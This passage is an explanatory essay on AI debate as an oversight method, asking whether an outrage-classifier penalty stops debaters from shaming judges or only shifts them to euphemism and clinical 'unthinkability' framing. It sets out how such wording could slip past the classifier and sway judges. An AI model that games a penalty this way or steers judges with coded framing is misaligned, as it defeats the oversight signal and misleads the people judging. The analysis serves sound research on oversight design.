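# Euphemism and coded framing as ways around outrage penalties in AI debate

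## AI debate on moral questions and the penalty on outraged language

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check themselves. Two language models, called debaters, are trained or prompted to argue opposite sides of a question and win the judge's verdict. The judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The verdict gives the overseer an answer and also trains the debaters, which earn reward for each win, so over many debates their style drifts towards whatever judges find convincing.

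In a debate on a moral question, a debater can use shame to persuade the judge, presenting the other side's option as so disgraceful that no decent person would consider it. The judge may then stop considering it. One remedy is an outrage penalty, in which a classifier scores each speech for moral outrage and the designer subtracts reward in proportion to the score. It is an open question whether this penalty stops debaters from using the tactic or only leads them to word it more politely.

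### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game while working at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss.

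"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of attack and reply, not everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. But if both agents are strong, Bob's win on this line is evidence about all the lines they didn't have time to argue.

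The method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an opponent can find the flaw in a debater's lie, and honesty becomes the best strategy. Irving and colleagues said that this assumption has to be tested in each setting. Because human judging is slow and expensive, they also expected designers to train a model to predict human verdicts and use it to judge most debates.

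In the 2018 design, the agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer, but many later experiments assign the sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives debaters typical instructions, which are to use logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric, never concede, and remember that winning is the primary objective. Under those rules, a model assigned the weaker side has to rely on something other than the merits to win.

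Theorists have meanwhile worked on the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob either disputes one of them or shows that small errors in a few of them would overturn her claim, in which case she loses. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts as support. Bob can therefore pick one of her supporting papers at random and catch her at least one time in four. The process repeats on smaller claims until a person answers the last one directly. The proofs take that person's answers as given, and according to Li and colleagues, all the earlier theory did the same.

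### Why moral questions are harder

In a debate on whether a government should pay kidney donors, one debater might argue that payment would bring more donors and fewer deaths on the waiting list, while the other opposes it. Parts of this dispute break down as the theory requires, into factual questions such as whether payment raises the number of donors and how often donors come to harm. The question of whether a state may buy a kidney at all does not break down this way, and the opponent of payment might open with it: "Only a monster would put a price on a human body."

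Researchers normally find out whether a judge was misled by comparing the verdict with a known answer. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues reported, two agents revealed pixels of a hidden handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debating agents. Researchers could calculate these percentages because every image was labeled with the correct digit. Similarly, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories with known culprits to show that rhetorical style shifts human verdicts. The kidney debate has no known answer. If the judge rejects payment after the "monster" line, nobody can mark the verdict wrong or tell from the verdict alone whether the judge weighed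 the question or avoided it out of discomfort.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which four language models gave stable answers when the wording changed. Before each debate, they told each model that the judge was a character likely to disagree with its earlier answer, then asked it to choose a side. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compute judge accuracy, so they counted wins and rated arguments instead. Models won more often when defending the position they had favoured beforehand, but a separate model, comparing their arguments in pairs, rated those for the opposite position as better. A high win rate on questions like these is therefore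 weak evidence of good argument, even before considering the effect of shaming language.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) takes the stricter view that debate's need for a ground truth weakens the case for using it in contested domains.

The same paper adds that good moral reasoning is hard to distinguish from rhetoric that merely justifies a verdict. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) measures which values each utterance in AI-generated debates appeals to, but such measurements don't show whether the judge decided well.

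Irving and colleagues anticipated that a sceptic could accept that debate works for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt it for "complex moral questions". They asked whether argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". They worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They also worried that a judge might cling to an emotionally convincing point after the other side had exposed a weaker one as misleading. But one study they cite, Goel and Vartanian (2011), found that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, so emotion itself may not be the problem. The "monster" line works through a narrower mechanism, which psychologists have studied in some detail.

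### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as so important that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Examples include human life, love, honour and justice. A taboo trade-off is an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary good such as money. The definition concerns the values people profess, and Tetlock and colleagues note that people's actual choices may differ.

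Taboo trade-offs are hard because making the comparison reflects badly on the person who makes it. Someone who puts a dollar figure on a friendship has shown that they are not much of a friend, or in the paper's words, "To compare is to destroy." This is different from the difficulty of comparing unlike things, such as apples and oranges, which people do every time they shop. People who see others make a taboo comparison respond with moral outrage, which the paper describes as a combination of anger, contempt, harsh judgments of character and a wish to punish. They also direct this outrage at people who tolerate that way of thinking in others or fail to punish it.

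For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups that ranged from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged five routine transactions, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones, such as selling votes, adoption rights for orphans, or human body parts for transplants. They rated how angry each transaction made them, whether the law should allow it, and whether a person willing to permit it was cruel, irrational or crazy. They also said whether they would feel insulted if someone asked for their views on it.

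On the combined seven-point index, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all reacted strongly. There were only twelve libertarians, and they hardly reacted. In their written answers, they reserved their anger for moral busybodies who wanted to stop other people's deals.

A second measure in the same experiment tested what Tetlock and colleagues call the "mere contemplation effect", in which people feel tainted after briefly considering a taboo option, even if they reject it. Every student was asked to volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights, half before judging the transactions and half afterwards. The mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to help when asked afterwards (5.68 and 5.46 on the seven-point scale) than beforehand (4.35 and 4.48),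 although they had only read and rated a list. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as moral cleansing, an effort to reaffirm one's good standing. They concede that the list may instead have made the threat of baby markets seem more real and worth opposing.

The second experiment is closer to a debate because it varied how long someone deliberated. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert can spend $1,000,000 on saving Johnny or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the other version, he has one liver and two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and took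 a long time. The story then ended with his choice.

Long deliberation looks corrupt when someone weighs a life against money, but respectful when the choice is between two lives. When Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money, outrage at him averaged 1.51. When he chose Johnny after long thought, it averaged 3.43, although the boy lived and the hospital paid the same bill in both stories. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then kept the money. In the tragic version, where two lives were at stake, participants thought better of him if he agonised (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

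### What this offers a debater

Debate needs a judge who will consider both options carefully. The experiments on taboo trade-offs suggest that people find it wrong even to deliberate over some options. A debater who gets the judge to see the question as a trade-off between money and the human body makes careful judging feel as wrong as the slow deliberation of the administrator in those experiments.

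The opponent's opening line in the kidney debate describes payment as "a price on a human body", which places the proposal among the taboo trade-offs. The word "monster" condemns the character of anyone who supports it, including the other debater and, by implication, a judge who is inclined to agree. Nothing in the line concerns how payment would affect donors or patients. This is unthinkability framing, which presents an option as one that decent or competent people do not weigh at all, instead of giving reasons against it. Such framing can also be calm or clinical.

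The opposing debater would usually answer a bad argument by going through the facts. Here the facts are numbers of donors, sums of money and years of life, and citing any of them prolongs the comparison that the judge has just been led to find indecent. Debate also relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but that offers little help here. "Only a monster would put a price on a human body" is hard to refute as a lie because it asserts almost nothing that could be false.

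Two later experiments in the same paper, both about insurance prices based on neighbourhood risk, indicate that the effect can extend to decisions as well as feelings. When participants read that the high-risk towns were mostly Black, racial liberals were more likely than the others to say that the company should not use the statistics whether or not they were true, but no more likely to dispute them. A debater who produces that reaction makes the other side's evidence irrelevant without contesting it. In the next experiment, participants set a price and then learned of the link with race. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22. There are serious arguments against pricing of that kind, so the result does not show that the liberals reasoned badly. It shows that learning of a taint can change a decision but, like the kidney debate, leaves open whether the change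 was right.

The tactic may be less effective than it seems. The participants were reacting to short stories and lists, and no advocate was arguing the other side. A judge with libertarian views might dismiss the line. The tragic version of the hospital story also provides material for a reply. The debater for payment can argue that because patients die while they wait, the real conflict is between their lives and the dignity or safety of donors, rather than between money and the body. If the judge accepts that description, long deliberation becomes respectable again. Experiments with debate judges would be needed to find out whether they accept it in practice.

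### The penalty

A designer who wants to discourage lines like this one can change what the debater earns:

**R = W − λc**

R is the debater's reward for a debate, and W is the judge's verdict, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An outrage classifier is a model that rates how much outrage a text expresses, and its rating is the outrage score c, from 0 to 1. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of outrage score.

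Suppose, using invented numbers, that the "monster" speech scores c = 0.9 and wins 60% of the time, while a speech that argues from harm to poor donors scores 0.1 and wins 50% of the time. With no penalty, the average reward is 0.60 for the first speech and 0.50 for the second, so training favours the first. With λ = 0.2, the first speech's average reward falls to 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42 and the second's to 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, so training favours the second. In general, the outraged speech has the higher average reward only when its advantage in win probability is larger than λ times its extra outrage score, which in this example means when λ is below 0.125.

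Setting λ takes judgment. If it is too low, debaters still gain more from outrage than they lose to the penalty. If it is very high, they will avoid anything that might raise the outrage score, including plain condemnation of things that deserve it. A debate about torture in which neither side may sound appalled would be strange and arguably less informative.

Without the penalty, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so one can gain only at the other's expense. The penalty changes the sum to 1 − λ(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the debaters' outrage scores, so both do better if both stay calm. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but decided against it, because nobody has a usable definition of honesty and the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. An outrage penalty is a smaller change to the game, since outrage can at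 least be scored and the debaters still compete for the verdict. But the penalty depends heavily on that score, which is only as good as the classifier that produces it.

### How an outrage classifier works

The best-known example is the Digital Outrage Classifier, which Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), a study of Twitter. They collected 26,000 tweets about five public controversies. Of these, 16,000 were about the confirmation hearings of US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, which had angered both liberals and conservatives. The rest were about episodes such as the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

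People then labelled each tweet as outraged or not. The instructions defined outrage as an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt about a perceived violation of the writer's own morals, together with blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting to punish them. Ten trained annotators, five liberals and five conservatives, rated each of the Kavanaugh tweets and agreed well (an intraclass correlation of .82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Expert annotators labelled the other 10,000.

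The classifier is simple by present standards. It converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, then feeds these lists in order into a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of the earlier text. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the human labels as closely as possible. On tweets held back from training, the classifier was right 75% of the time. Judging by the shares reported for each controversy, about 44% of all the tweets contained outrage, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right about 56% of the time. Part of the classifier's error comes from the task itself, since replacing one of eight experts with the classifier on a sample of 500 tweets left the group's reliability practically unchanged.

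It also measures something narrower than negativity. Its output agreed with that of an ordinary negative-sentiment classifier in only 29% of cases. This is useful for a designer who wants debaters to keep criticising each other.

The designer needs a penalty between 0 and 1 and can use the classifier's estimate of the probability that a tweet expresses outrage, which Popular Science explained in *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*. This probability doesn't measure the intensity or amount of outrage, so a short, unmistakable flash of contempt can score as high as a long tirade. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues also warn that the classifier may transfer poorly to other platforms and topics, and they tell researchers to validate it on each new sample. A debate speech written by a language model, which runs several paragraphs and has no hashtags, is very different from a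 2018 tweet.

### Whose outrage do the labels record?

The labels come from readers, who overestimate outrage. In a Twitter field survey, Brady, Luo and colleagues (*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, 2023) asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote their messages, and asked others to judge the same messages. The observers inferred more intense outrage than the writers reported. The gap was wider among observers who spent more time on social media to learn about politics.

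This is a plain source of error in research on human feelings, but less clearly one for a debate penalty. The designer cares about how the speech affects the judge, who is also a reader, so a label that records how the speech comes across may be the right one. But readers differ. A classifier trained on labels from people heavily exposed to political argument could give a high score to a firm but unangry objection, and debaters would then be penalized for being forthright. Trained annotators with written criteria, like those who labelled the 2021 tweets, may be less prone to this error than casual observers, though the survey did not test them.

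### What detectors can do in 2026

Newer detectors of moral language are more capable, but most of them sort text by moral foundation rather than by outrage. They identify whether it appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity (which some studies call sanctity). Someone can appeal to purity calmly, so these detectors could in principle pick up moral pressure that an outrage classifier misses.

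Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, describe one such system, CHARM, which is built on a language model with eight billion parameters. They tested it on nine datasets. The closest match to AI debate is a set of 320 debate arguments on 16 topics, which they kept out of training. CHARM's AUC on this set was .87, meaning that it scores a text containing a given moral appeal above a text without it about 87% of the time. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms in yes-or-no classification, was only .54, compared with .72 on Twitter posts of a kind it had trained on. The AUC is probably the more relevant figure because the penalty uses a graded score. The AUC held up well on the debate arguments but fell to .77 and .73 on two collections of short statements about everyday social norms.

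General-purpose models have a mixed record when simply asked to do the labelling. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompted models missed between 58% and 90% of the texts that appealed to loyalty or sanctity, while a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task did better throughout. Sanctity is the foundation closest to the claim that a body should have no price. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. In Fu and Rizoiu's comparison, a more elaborate prompting method matched CHARM's AUC on the debate arguments, which suggests that the gap depends a lot on the prompt.

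Implicit wording is harder to handle, and Fu and Rizoiu observe that methods based on word lists struggle with it. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts in which writers use moral values to press a demand, the moral pressure often depends on what the reader infers from the situation, with little or no openly moral vocabulary. Human annotators also found such cases difficult, so better models alone may not solve the problem, because people have to agree on the labels first.

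"Only a monster would put a price on a human body" is an easier case. It condemns a violation, expresses contempt and assigns blame, so it meets all three of the 2021 criteria, and a good outrage classifier should give it a high score. A sentence that made the same judgment about payment without contempt would fail the second criterion. An annotator who followed the instructions would label it as not expressing outrage, and a classifier that gave it a low score would be working as designed.

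## Calling an option unthinkable in calm or clinical words

An opponent of kidney payments can drop the word "monster" and instead tell the judge that "no medical ethics board would review remunerated procurement" (paying people for their kidneys). An outrage classifier should score this sentence near zero because it contains no anger or name-calling. But the opponent is still telling the judge not to consider the option, without giving a reason.

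Both lines are unthinkability framing, because they make considering the option look like a sign of bad character or poor understanding. *The boundaries of the thinkable* (Tetlock and Oppenheimer, 2008), an essay about environmental politics, argues that communities of like-minded people treat anyone who asks what is so special about a sacred value as a "dim-witted or ill-intentioned" outsider. The "monster" line accuses supporters of payment of bad intentions, while the ethics-board line accuses them of not knowing how medicine works, which can be said calmly.

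### Outrage in the text, outrage in the judge, and refusal to weigh

An outrage classifier measures only the outrage that a text expresses. The designer probably cares more about the outrage that the judge feels, and about whether the speech tells the judge not to weigh an option at all. These often go together, but each can occur without the others, as some lines from the kidney debate illustrate:

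| Line | Expresses outrage | Rules out weighing |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a monster would put a price on a human body." | Yes | Yes |
| "No medical ethics board would review remunerated procurement." | No | Yes |
| "It is sickening that brokers cheat donors, and this scheme would do nothing to stop them." | Yes | No |
| "Payment would attract donors who are too poor to refuse." | No | No |

The table has no column for the outrage a line evokes, because that depends on the judge. A calm account of a donor left with an untreated infection may infuriate a judge who would only roll their eyes at the word "monster".

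Some evidence suggests that people can refuse to weigh an option without feeling strongly about it. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) gave 84 students at the University of Zurich three decisions each. The students made the choices themselves, while participants in the hospital experiment judged an administrator's choice. In one taboo trade-off, the student was the president of a village authority and had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. In the tragic version, the choice was between flood protection and job training for unemployed adolescents. The routine decision was between a job with more pay and one with more holiday.

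On a seven-point scale of difficulty, the students rated the taboo decisions easiest (2.34), the routine one slightly harder (2.89) and the tragic ones much harder (5.25). The taboo decisions caused only a little more negative emotion than the routine one (3.28 against 2.90), while the tragic ones averaged 4.75. A second experiment with 130 students found the same order of difficulty, but this time the difference in negative emotion between taboo and routine decisions was not statistically reliable.

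Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a sacred value can serve as a shortcut, a single reason that is enough to settle the choice. Their results fit that idea but do not establish it. The students overwhelmingly preferred flood protection to a nicer square, but that choice is also easy for someone who weighs costs and benefits carefully. The scenarios were also rather tame, and they point out that other researchers had found considerably stronger emotions in response to taboo issues.

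Their questionnaire may be more useful to a designer than their results. It directly measures refusal to trade by asking people how far they agree that something is inviolable or that nobody should sacrifice it. In earlier studies, its correlation with measures of moral outrage was above .76, but the two still formed separate factors. At a correlation of .76, one measure accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. These figures describe people's attitudes rather than their writing, but they suggest why an outrage classifier might seem to detect unthinkability framing adequately in ordinary human argument and still miss a good deal of it.

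### A test for unthinkability framing

Annotators can distinguish this framing from ordinary argument by checking whether a sentence gives a reason that could be outweighed or rules out weighing the option at all.

One way to apply the test is to imagine that the other debater accepts the sentence and then adds a large benefit or removes a harm. "Payment would attract donors who are too poor to refuse" is a reason. The other debater can reply that the scheme would exclude donors below a certain income, or that the lives saved justify the risk, and the judge can weigh that reply against the reason. But if the other debater accepts that no ethics board would review the proposal, the judge has nothing to weigh, because doubling the number of lives saved would not make the proposal more respectable to discuss.

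Tetlock similarly tested people's objections to markets in organs and adoption. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post summarising the surveys, 90% of respondents opposed such markets. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers for organs or babies, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that all non-market methods had failed. Opposition fell to 60%.

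So about a third of the opponents had objections that a better proposal could answer. Some of the rest may have refused to weigh the matter at all, while others may have had different objections or found the imagined world too far-fetched to take seriously.

A refusal is also stronger evidence that someone considers an option unthinkable if it persists when the harm is very small. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, note that most people would reject a substantial decline in their children's health whatever they got in return, but this could be the result of weighing a very large harm. In the kidney debate, an annotator could imagine that the payment is a $20 gift card. The worry about donors too poor to refuse nearly disappears, but the ethics-board line still applies as before.

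For a more formal version, annotators could adapt the five statements in Hanselmann and Tanner's final questionnaire. Three express refusal to trade: that people should not sacrifice the thing "no matter what the benefits", that nobody can put a monetary value on it, and that it involves inviolable values. The other two express willingness to trade: that cost-benefit analysis is appropriate, and that the respondent can be flexible if the situation demands it. An annotator could rate how far a speech pushes the judge towards the first group and away from the second. But a speech that carefully argues for a belief in human rights would also push the judge that way.

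### Hard cases

The ethics-board line says that no board would *review* payment, which implies that there is nothing to consider. If the debater had said that no board would *approve* it, they would have been predicting a verdict, and the judge could have asked what the board's reasons would be. The line is still a factual prediction, however, so the other debater can ask which boards have refused and whether anyone has asked them. The "monster" line could not be questioned in this way. Professional wording may therefore make the tactic easier to answer, if the opponent notices it.

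**An absolute right.** Suppose a debater says, "A person's body is not something the state may buy, however many lives the purchase would save." Applied literally, the test flags this sentence because the sentence excludes a benefit from consideration. But it states a recognised kind of moral position, often called deontological, in which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other debater can argue that no such right exists, or that it does not cover a willing seller. The judge can still weigh these arguments, though they concern the right itself and not the number of lives saved.

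The test needs refining here, because a claim can exclude some costs and benefits from the comparison and still leave the judge free to ask whether the claim is true. Calling an option unthinkable discourages that question too, by making it embarrassing to ask. A debater who defends an absolute right with arguments should pass, but one who implies that only a fool or a brute would want to hear the arguments should not. Even people who dislike taboos commonly hold absolute positions. Bet On It, which calls many popular taboos silly, also says that murdering innocent people for their organs is wrong even if it would save many lives.

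The test does not depend on whether the debater sincerely believes in the right. A model that argues an assigned side may have no settled view, and even if it had one, an annotator could not determine it from the transcript.

If a debater accurately tells the judge that the main transplant societies have studied payment for organs and oppose it, a non-expert judge has good reason to give this some weight. The report could still be outweighed, because the other debater can answer with newer evidence or show that the societies only considered unregulated markets. The report becomes unthinkability framing if the first debater adds that nobody competent still discusses the matter.

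The ethics-board line might also be true, so annotators cannot rely on truth alone. They should ask whether the professionals reached their position by examining the option and whether the debater tells the judge what they found. A bare appeal to consensus is a borderline case, and annotators will probably disagree about it.

Claims about what all decent people think are easier to check. *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions* describes an online experiment on paying kidney donors. Respondents' views ranged from deontological to strongly consequentialist, meaning that some judged mainly by results. The median respondent would support payments by a public agency if they raised the annual supply of kidneys by six percentage points, but would require thirty points for private transactions, a difference that came from concerns about fairness. At least half of these respondents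 would therefore accept public payment for a large enough benefit. Tetlock found 90% opposition in his surveys, but he had asked about markets, which differ from payment by a public agency.

The line about brokers who cheat donors expresses justified disgust, but it also identifies a harm and a defect in the scheme. The other debater can answer it by proposing a public agency in place of brokers. The line passes the test, but an outrage classifier might score it 0.8. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the debater would lose 0.16 of reward, equivalent to 16 percentage points of win probability. A debater who used the ethics-board line would lose almost no reward.

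In all of these cases the annotator needs to read the whole speech. The ethics-board line is little more than a flourish if two paragraphs on surgical complications follow it, but it is the debater's entire case if nothing does.

### Softening one's own proposal and condemning the rival's

A euphemism is a milder term for something and a dysphemism is a harsher one. "Donor compensation" and "organ selling" can refer to the same scheme, with supporters preferring the first term and opponents the second.

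Supporters of paying organ donors can hide a taboo trade-off by calling the payment "donor compensation". The phrase sounds routine because people often compensate each other for lost wages and travel costs. It is accurate if the scheme only repays such losses. If the scheme pays a fee for the organ itself, the phrase hides the exchange of money for part of a body, and someone judging the proposal may never notice anything to object to.

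The opponent can use clinical wording for the reverse purpose, to mark the rival's option as outside proper practice. "Remunerated procurement" does this, and so would calling payment "contraindicated". Doctors call a treatment contraindicated when something about the patient makes it unsafe. By applying the word to a policy, the opponent suggests there is a medical rule against it without naming the danger.

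Clinical terms are a common source of euphemisms, but they can also be more frightening than everyday words. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* describes two hypothetical patients with the same symptoms after a heart attack. One doctor tells his patient that he has "heart failure", and the patient becomes very anxious. The other doctor speaks of "a bit of fluid on the lungs", and his patient is content and thinks his illness much less severe. Neither doctor says anything false, but the everyday phrase is the euphemism here.

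Even words that seem neutral can affect a reader's impression. Linguists use the term semantic prosody for the positive or negative tone a word takes on from the words it usually appears with. "Cause", for instance, tends to appear with unpleasant outcomes, while "produce" does not. Hauser and Schwarz (2023), in *Semantic prosody*, review experiments in which near-synonyms of this kind left markedly different impressions. Participants thought more highly of a bank whose slogan used "lend" than of one whose slogan used "loan", although they regarded the two verbs as synonyms. People also tend to complete a sentence containing such a word with words of the same tone.

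A debater could use this by writing that payment would "cause" a change in who donates. An outrage classifier would not flag the verb, and most readers would not object to it. But these experiments only concern impressions, and having a slightly worse impression of a policy is very different from refusing to consider it.

### How much a euphemism changes moral judgment

The most direct evidence comes from four studies with 1,906 US residents, reported in *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021). Participants read short statements about what somebody had done, using either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. In one statement, Emily worked at either "a meat processing plant" or "a slaughterhouse", according to *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021). Other pairs were "neutralizing" and "killing", and "enhanced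 interrogation" and "torture".

In the first two studies, participants said how far they agreed with the action, how true and how deceptive the statement was, and whether it was strictly speaking a lie. In the third, they rated how trustworthy and moral the speaker was and how much criticism the speaker deserved. In the fourth, some participants also received factual details about the event, while others had only the statement.

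Participants judged actions more favourably when the statement used the agreeable term. Details about the event reduced this effect but did not remove it. Participants also saw both kinds of wording as largely truthful and quite distinct from lies, and they thought speakers who used them were considerably more trustworthy and moral than liars. Walker said in the University of Waterloo's *The truth about doublespeak* that speakers can often manipulate language this way without anyone correcting them.

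These findings matter for debate because its defence against dishonesty depends on someone recognising a lie. If the judge sees "donor compensation" as a truthful description, an opponent who calls it deceptive may only look petty. The opponent may do better to say who would pay, how much, and for what, since the studies suggest that these details would weaken the phrase's effect.

The study has two limitations for people designing AI debates. Each statement used either an agreeable or a disagreeable loaded term, so we can't tell whether the agreeable term improved people's opinions or the disagreeable one damaged them. And as Walker told Kara-Yakoubian, the people and events were fictional and the speaker was unknown, so participants could not allow for the speaker's bias or self-interest. A debate judge, by contrast, knows that each debater is trying to win.

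A study by Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski found a similar result for one of the same pairs (Ohio University, 2019). People were less supportive of interrogation practices framed as "torture" than of those framed as "enhanced interrogation".

An experiment on corporate social responsibility comes closer to isolating the effect of euphemism, because it compared euphemisms with plain terms rather than harsh ones. In *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'*, participants judged six scenarios of ethical or unethical business conduct. They found the unethical practices significantly less unethical when the description was euphemistic. Most of the euphemisms also changed people's stated willingness to sign a petition for or against the practice. The euphemisms worked even on respondents who considered firms hypocritical, which suggests that suspicion may not protect a judge from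 them. Knowing that a particular speaker wants to win may be stronger protection than a general suspicion of companies, but the experiment does not address this.

In the studies reported in *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments*, Stanley and Neck (2025) described bribery and fraud to a total of 3,081 participants, using either a euphemistic label or its plain equivalent. People who read the euphemism thought the offence less severe and, as a result, were less inclined to punish the offender. Like debate judges, the participants were third parties with no stake in the case. Psychologists include a wish to punish in their definition of moral outrage, so a softer label seems to reduce one part of the outrage that a taboo trade-off would otherwise provoke.

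Stanley and Neck also tried to undo the effect by having the euphemism openly translated into plain words. This helped, but participants did not adjust their judgments enough. In the kidney debate, the equivalent reply would be, "By 'donor compensation' my opponent means paying people for their kidneys." On this evidence, the reply is worth making but would probably not remove all of the softening.

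### Redescribing a taboo trade-off

A euphemism can make an act sound nicer, and it can also change what kind of decision the person judging it thinks it is. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reviewed research on taboo trade-offs and concluded that people often go along with them once somebody redescribes them as routine or tragic. He called moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

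"Donor compensation" is a routine redescription because it groups payment with ordinary reimbursements. The reply that weighs patients' lives against donors' safety is a tragic redescription. Either may lead the judge to consider payment after all. But the routine version leaves out the value that made the question difficult, while the tragic version presents both values and the judge has to decide between them.

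Using a softening phrase is therefore not always bad debating practice. If the opponent has already called paying kidney donors monstrous, a milder description may let the judge consider the idea. A fair description should still let the judge work out who gives what to whom. "Regulated payment for kidney donation" does so without contempt, while "donor compensation" may leave that unclear.

Commercial language can upset people even when everyone accepts that money changes hands. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, studied the marketing of religion and medicine. Consumers expect organisations to make a profit, but they may find it morally distressing when those with a communal mission, such as health, openly use commercial strategies like value-based pricing. A supporter of kidney payments therefore has good reason to avoid words like "price" and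 "market", even in an honest speech.

A debater could also admit that the proposal involves a hard trade-off. In another study that Bet On It summarises, Tetlock tested how people react when politicians do this. He sorted students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups and showed them politicians who took a position on abortion. Some denied any trade-off. Others acknowledged one and said they were uncertain, or explained at length the philosophical considerations on each side.

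The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected them, and it won little approval from the other side. Only the deeply ambivalent students preferred it. If debate judges react the same way, a debater does better to be open about a trade-off when the judge is truly undecided and to hide it when the judge has firm views. However, a debater who was assigned a position may not seem to be betraying a side, as a politician can.

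### Calm wording that condemns

Most of this research concerns wording that makes an act seem more acceptable. It supports the worry that a debater could hide a taboo trade-off in its own proposal, but offers much less support for the worry about the ethics-board line, in which calm wording makes the rival's option seem unacceptable. The experiments did include condemnatory terms, such as "torture" and "slaughterhouse", but these are vivid and blunt. No participant read a calm, technical sentence whose point was that an option deserves no consideration.

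The closest evidence comes from party politics. Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Partisan language in a polarized world*, recruited 1,121 Democrats and Republicans for two experiments on loaded descriptions of political events. For a change in voting rules, the liberal wording was "expand voting rights", the conservative wording was "reduce election security", and the neutral wording was "expand mail-in voting". "Reduce election security" condemns the change in calm words, and the neutral wording provides the baseline that the 2021 studies lacked.

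Partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's wording more than those who used neutral wording, and they trusted speakers who used the other side's wording far less. Descriptions that suited each party also pushed Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes to the events further apart. PsyPost's *More biased, more trustworthy* reports that this effect was weaker when participants had more details, but did not disappear.

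Walker (2023) also presents this work in his dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, where he reports that partisans rated speakers who used their own side's loaded terms as more open-minded than speakers who used neutral ones. A judge who leans against kidney payments might likewise hear "remunerated procurement" as the language of a fair and careful expert, while a judge who leans toward them might distrust the debater for using it.

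Even so, "reduce election security" would pass the test as an ordinary reason, because it names a drawback that someone could weigh against easier voting. The experiments show that a calm, slanted phrase can shift attitudes and trust, but not whether it can persuade people to stop weighing an option's merits. To find out, researchers would have to hold the option and the facts constant and vary only whether the speaker calls the option monstrous, professionally out of the question or simply harmful. They would then have to measure the judge's willingness to consider the option as well as the verdict. Whether jargon alone impresses debate judges is a separate question, since a debater can also use technical language to give reasons.

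## Insinuation and selective emphasis

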